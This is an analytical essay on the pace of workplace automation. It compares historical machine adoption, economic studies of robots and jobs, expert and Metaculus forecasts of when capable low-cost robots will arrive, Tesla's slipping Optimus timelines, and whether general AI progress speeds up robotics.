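General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in a New Jersey factory in 1961, five years after McLean's first voyage. More than 60 years later, manufacturers worldwide have only about one robot for every 56 employees. Even if each robot did the work of three people, robots would do only about 5% of the total work.

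A dial exchange did the same job in every city, and a container could hold almost any cargo that fitted inside. Scripted robots, which need new programs and usually new fixtures for each job, spread first in car factories and much more slowly wherever parts or products varied.

Economists disagree about how many jobs these robots have eliminated. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Since nobody had counted robots in each area, they estimated exposure from the industries there:

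exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

If car makers add 20 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any, a town with 10% of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 2, and a town with 1% has an exposure of 0.2. Acemoglu and Restrepo based their measure on how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe, to avoid mistaking an American boom or slump for the effect of robots.

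"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per 1,000 workers in an area reduced the share of people there with jobs by 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas. That comparison can't give the national effect, because cheaper goods from a town with robots may create jobs elsewhere. The paper used a model of trade between areas to account for this and estimated a national loss of 0.2 points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot.

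In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots had no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Their comparison misses jobs lost outside the industries that bought robots, such as in shops where laid-off factory workers used to spend their wages. Feigenbaum and Gross cite several studies of individual firms in which automation increased employment at the firms that adopted it, but such firms may grow by taking customers from competitors, who then cut jobs.

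The choice of method can't explain every disagreement. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues compared German regions much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had compared American ones. They found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Most workers already in the factories kept a job with the same employer, while young people found fewer openings there. One likely reason the existing workers stayed is that German firms and worker representatives negotiated to keep them, much as the dockworkers' unions did. Among telephone operators, by contrast, the existing workers lost most.

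### The cases compared

The table includes the farm machines from the previous section. "10% to 90%" is how long the machine's share of the work took to rise from 10% to 90%. The figures for the tractor and the tomato harvester are interpolated from shares in nearby years.

| Machine | First working version | First commercial use | 10% to 90% | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines, Britain | 1760s | About 1770 | Unknown; factories had taken over by the 1830s | Disputed: costly labour, or merchants' wish for more control |
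| Grain reaper, US | Early 1830s | 1830s | Unknown; sales surged in the 1850s | Larger farms and costlier labour |
| Automatic telephone exchange, US | About 1890 | 1890s; 1919 at AT&T | Unknown; 32% in 1930, 60% in 1940, all by 1978 | Cost of manual switching in large cities |
| Tractor, US | 1890s | 1900s | About 32 years (share of pulling power) | General-purpose designs, then higher wages |
| Cotton picker, US | 1930s | 1948 | About 16 years | Lower cost than hand picking; herbicides |
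| Shipping container | 1956 | 1956 | Unknown | Cheaper loading, once ports and unions had adapted |
| Tomato harvester, California | Late 1950s | By 1961 | About 6 years | End of the Bracero programme |
| Scripted industrial robot | About 1960 | 1961 | Not reached in manufacturing as a whole | Repetitive work in car factories |

Of these machines, the tomato harvester spread the fastest, but it harvested only one crop in one state. The industrial robot could in principle do many jobs, but it has replaced the smallest share of the work it might do. Even if a general-purpose robot could learn new tasks cheaply, customers would still need to change their buildings and routines to use it. AT&T took decades to make such changes, even though it owned the whole telephone system.

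### The bias in choosing fast cases

Historians write about machines that replaced many people, so a list of famous cases leaves out most of the slow ones and nearly all the failures. Suppose that out of ten promising machines, three replace most workers within ten years, four take 40 years and three never sell. Someone who studies only the three fast ones will conclude that promising machines replace most workers within ten years, even though seven of the ten take longer or fail.

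Most of the cases here have this problem, as do the wartime factories used earlier to estimate robot production. Schneider calls hand spinning atypical because it employed so many people and its productivity rose so much. Schneider and Vipond nevertheless argue that the Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent large enough for the changes now expected. They may be right about the scale of the effects on workers, but a single extreme case can't show how likely such a change is. The study of 265 innovations mentioned earlier is a better starting point for estimating speed. Its most common range was 15 to 30 years, though even that sample probably contains few machines that never caught on.

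How long automation seems to take also depends on the starting date. Automatic telephone switching took almost 90 years from the first working exchange to the last conversion, or 59 years from AT&T's first installation, while the changeover in a single small city took a few minutes. A forecaster can make robot adoption look fast by counting only from when robots work well and are cheap, which leaves out the decades needed to reach that point.

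Comparisons within a case are less affected by this bias because they include slow adopters as well as fast ones. Growers in the Southeast adopted the cotton picker years after growers in the West, where it saved more money, and large cities generally got dial telephones before small ones. But differences in savings and city size leave much of the timing unexplained. Lowell got the same kind of exchange 14 years after Lawrence, and nothing about the two towns' size or industry would have predicted that gap.

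## When capable low-cost robots are expected

A forecast that robots will take over a job can refer to any of three dates. The laboratory date is when a robot first does the task in a test. The break-even date is when it does the task at a customer's site for less than a worker costs. The adoption date is when robots do most of that work. For cotton in the American Southeast, a picking machine worked in field trials in the 1930s, became consistently cheaper than hand pickers about 25 years later, in 1961, and picked about 90% of the crop by 1969. The break-even date comes sooner for employers who pay higher wages.

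### What robots will be able to do

In the 2025 podcast episode *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence when a robot could run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine said it would probably take less than ten years and, when pressed, called five years a good median, which means 2030. His estimate was for a robot that could cook, shop and do the laundry for six months or a year after the owner gave it instructions once.

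Patel concluded that robots would be able to do most blue-collar work by then. Levine wouldn't estimate what share of that work they could do. He expects robots to start with one narrow job, such as making coffee, and take on more as they improve, with people working alongside them. His 2030 estimate is therefore for a robot that works in a laboratory, or at most for a first product.

Levine also hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing something customers wanted, so that it could learn from its own work. Physical Intelligence opened its online service about a year later, and Almond began using it to finish metal parts. That is roughly on schedule, though neither company has shown that the robot costs less than a worker.

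Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus opened a series of robotics questions in April 2026, alongside Denain and Rivière's report on production. In early December, 16 Metaculus forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. On another question, 19 forecasters expected commercially available robots to be able to build a personal computer by August 2030, four and a half years after Rivière and Denain found that no robot had attempted all the cabling. Both groups are small, and neither question's title mentions speed or cost. A larger group of 53 forecasters expected a reliable household robot in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038 (Metaculus, 2024).

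In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in October 2025. Unitree already sells a humanoid for $4,500, so the uncertainty is about whether a robot in this price range will be able to learn from video. A robot could meet both the price and learning conditions and still work too slowly to save a factory money.

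### When robots will cost less than workers

Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes two professional forecasters with different views on warehouse robots. Nathan Metzger thinks it nearly inevitable that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids still experimental because they use a lot of energy, work slowly, cost too much and have immature perception and dexterity. Saloky is describing the present, so both could be right.

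Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He adds that it could improve a lot and still fit that description. A robot can break even without human dexterity on a job that suits suction cups or two fingers, so many robots could be profitable before 2036 even if his forecast is right. He and Levine disagree much more about housework than about moving boxes.

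Brooks has published dated predictions about technology since 2018. By his own assessment they have held up well, though slightly too optimistic overall. His objections to humanoids have been less consistently accurate. In January 2026 he wrote that the companies' robots had demonstrated no practical work and had batteries that lasted minutes, but Digit had been moving totes under a commercial contract since 2024, and AGIBOT's G2 runs for about four hours. His rejection of one chief executive's claim that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030 is better supported. That would take about 13 million robots, or 200 years of output at the late-2026 rate.

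City News Service reports that the industry in China doesn't expect humanoids to assemble wiring harnesses, weld, paint or polish in car factories for at least eight years, or until about 2034. The article, by an analyst of Chinese industry, doesn't explain how the estimate was made. The estimate applies only to humanoids, since scripted arms already weld and paint. The delay matters more for wiring, because scripted robots handle flexible cables poorly.

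The lowest cost forecast is from the research group RethinkX, whose *When will the disruption of labor occur and how long it take* (2026) projects that robot labour will cost less than $1 an hour before 2035 and less than 10 cents before 2045. RethinkX's research director, Adam Dorr, co-wrote the earlier estimate of $2–10 an hour.

At $1 an hour, the 20,000 working hours assumed in the earlier estimate allow $20,000 for all costs. Unitree's humanoids, at an average of $24,000, are already close to that price. But a slow robot still needs several hours to do one hour of a person's work.

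At 10 cents an hour, the lifetime budget shrinks to $2,000. Electricity takes about $600, leaving $1,400 for the robot, its repairs, its computing and any human help. A supervisor paid $30 an hour would use up the whole 10 cents even if they looked after 300 robots. The projection therefore requires very cheap hardware and almost no human help.

### When robots will do most of the work

RethinkX expects robots to largely replace human labour by 2045, because it finds that a technology usually takes 15 to 20 years to spread once it is cheaper and better than the old one. Its examples include cars, which replaced horses for most road travel in 15 years. But tractors on American farms took about 32 years to go from 10% to 90% of pulling power. RethinkX's list also includes only technologies that succeeded.

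In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks expects a much longer wait. He argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, hardware takes longer, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of large-scale deployment. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987. In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks's examples are also selected, and the tomato harvester spread far faster than they did.

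The two sides expect very different growth in production. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks describes as very high for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid robot output would take about 16 years to grow from 64,000 a year to 10 million. Denain and Rivière think output could reach 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged.

Rivière, who also forecasts for Metaculus, points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take 10.5 million robots if each worked two shifts at a third of a person's speed. Even at 1.5 to 3 million robots a year, manufacturers would need three and a half to seven years to build them. So even if Metzger is right that warehouse robots will go on sale before 2030, most warehouse workers could still have their jobs in 2033.

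Cotra and Lee debated a stricter milestone, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main example is Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. He also expects people to keep doing the last 1% of many jobs, which are scattered enough that a mine in Chile, for example, would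 need someone in Chile.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks by consulting textbooks and learning from trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AI might design tiny machines based on biology instead of relying on conventional robots, so her ten-year estimate is not purely a forecast about robots.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When | Kind of date | Interest in the outcome |
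|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine, to Patel | A robot runs a house | About 2030 | Laboratory | His company sells robot models |
| Metaculus | Robots build a computer | August 2030 | Laboratory | None known |
| Metaculus | Robots build a small house | August 2032 | Laboratory | None known |
| Metzger, on Metaculus | Several companies sell competent warehouse robots | Before 2030 | Near break-even | Professional forecaster |
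| City News Service | Humanoids wire, weld and paint in car factories | 2034 or later | Break-even | None known |
| RethinkX | A robot's hour costs less than $1 | Before 2035 | Break-even, if robots match workers' output | Its research promotes the idea of rapid disruption |
| Brooks | Robots in use approach the dexterity of human hands | After 2036 | Stricter than break-even for many jobs | His company builds robots without such hands |
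| RethinkX | Robots have largely replaced human labour | By 2045 | Adoption | As above |
| Cotra | AI and robots need no people | Over 50% within ten years | Beyond adoption | AI researcher |
| Lee | AI and robots need no people | Median of 50 years | Beyond adoption | Journalist |

The forecasters give laboratory dates within about two years of one another, but they disagree far more about how long it will take to make capable robots cheap and common.

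### Tesla's schedule for Optimus

Companies' own schedules cover all three dates, and Tesla has published enough of them to check. In early 2024, Elon Musk expected Optimus to be doing real tasks in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and thought outside sales could begin by the end of 2025. Electrek's *Elon Musk delays Tesla Optimus humanoid robot timeline* (2024) reported the first postponement in July 2024.

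| When Musk said it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Real tasks in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | No productive work there at the start of 2026 |
| Early 2024 | Outside sales possible by the end of 2025 | First deliveries now expected in late 2027 |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026, "hopefully" | First production-quality robots in October 2026 |
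| January 2025 | 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Several hundred |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

The count for 2025 comes from International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. According to Clubic's *Elon Musk admet qu'Optimus est le produit le plus dur à fabriquer*, about 1,000 robots at Tesla's sites in early 2026 were only collecting training data. Yet Tesla had claimed in June 2024 that two robots were working autonomously in its factories.

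Over about two and a half years, Tesla's date for delivering Optimus to outside customers slipped by two years, so customers are only about six months closer to getting a robot. Besides production, the robot's AI remains an obstacle. La Opinión's *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?* quotes Musk saying in October that the AI still needs a lot of work before it is useful for open-ended tasks.

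The new target, reported in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), comes to about a million robots a year. Tesla had reportedly planned to reach 1,000 a week by the end of September 2026. Even if it did, output would then have to double about every three and a half months to meet the target. Musk has a personal reason to set high targets, since part of his pay depends on Tesla delivering a million of the robots within a decade.

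Tesla missed its target dates for both useful work and production, even though it has more experience of mass production than most robot makers. How late other companies will be can't be predicted from one company's delays.

State of AI, a yearly review of the field, reports that its sceptical forecast about investment in humanoid robots was also wrong. Investors put roughly $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. Metaculus forecasters now give an 80% chance that before 2031 some organisation or government will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing. Such spending could bring the break-even date forward, but it could also go to robots that never break even.

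### Does progress in AI carry over to robots?

The strongest reason to expect robots to improve quickly is that their policies now build on general AI models. Levine told Patel that this gives robots a kind of common sense. A modern model can infer what might happen if a robot walks across a floor marked as slippery, an inference no self-driving car could make in 2009. Robots also combine skills in ways nobody planned. For example, when one of the company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts, it put one back in the bin before folding the other.

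*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well general language models control robots. The combined score on its tasks rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. But models directing every movement of a simulated arm completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated each command. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

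The models did much better when they supervised a VLA that moved the arm. Their supervision slightly worsened results on tasks the VLA could already do, but the strongest models helped with tasks it couldn't do alone. The models could also do some of a robotics researcher's work. In four hours, the best ones designed rewards and trained policies for legged robots. Berman and colleagues' results suggest that general AI will speed up planning and research before it can replace the specialised policy that moves the arm.

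Lee doubts that the final gains in reliability will come as quickly. He says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Levine responds to such comparisons that perception has improved since then, and that robots can learn from their mistakes, while a similar mistake on the road would be disastrous. That is true when a robot folds a shirt badly, but it helps less in a factory where each mistake ruins a $20 product.

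A more specific objection is the shortage of physical data. City News Service reports that training a general robot model typically takes tens of millions of hours of real robot data, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. It reports scores of 30 to 60 for models trained on simulation alone and around 80 for those that add data from training centres, and says that only data from working production lines raises the success rate above 98%.

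A rich company could buy many of those hours. Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots for training, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*. Working one shift a day, 10,000 robots would record about 25 million hours a year. At $10.42 an hour for each robot and $30 an hour for its human operator, the data would cost about $1 billion, a third of what investors put into humanoids in 2025. But Levine warns that just hiring 100 times as many operators would mainly teach robots more tasks. Making them fast and reliable takes the right kinds of data, and he said his company didn't yet fully know what those were.

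Better software can't speed up every hardware test. Checking that a hand lasts for the 500,000 parts required in the 40-second example takes about 230 days at normal speed, even running day and night. Engineers can test many hands at once, but each redesign may need another long test. Simpler robots have already proved durable. Brooks reports that a Sawyer, a one-armed robot made by his former company, worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and ran for 35,236 hours, or about 14 years of single shifts.

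On-site work is harder to speed up by either route. AGIBOT and Longcheer spent nearly ten months getting robots to test tablets reliably. AI could write much of the software for such a project, but somebody still has to move the conveyors and replace faulty sensors. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect AI to direct human workers before robots can do everything themselves. That could make installation faster even before robot hands improve.

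Progress in general AI is therefore most likely to bring the laboratory date forward. The break-even date depends more on wear, rare failures and the cost of installation, and there is less evidence of rapid improvement in these areas.

### What would settle the disagreement

Robots already at work offer the clearest test of whether AI progress carries over to physical work. The Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng are meant to load a part in 15 seconds, less than half the time they take now. If a new model lets them reach that speed with the same bodies and little extra data from the factory, that would support the view that AI progress carries over. If they need new hands or months of practice at each station, physical constraints are limiting how fast they improve.

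If the G2 repeatedly switched products within the four hours AGIBOT claims, without specialist engineers, it would show that the ten months at Longcheer were mostly a one-time effort. If the next factory also takes ten months, costs will fall much more slowly than robot prices.

Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies are making. She would push her forecast back if the learning methods behind recent robots stagnated. Lee would bring his forward if companies started making many cheap, reliable humanoids, even ones with poor hands, because factories could redesign machines to suit them. If specialised robots spread instead while people still carried parts and made repairs, he would see that as a sign that human workers remain essential. Cotra would still count it as progress if the number of people needed kept falling.

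Sales alone can't show whether the robots are worth their cost while so few of the buyers are factories. State of AI is tracking whether customers renew their contracts, how heavily they use the robots, how often people intervene, and what maintenance and integration cost. A factory that orders more robots after paying those costs for a year has probably found a job where they are worth the money.
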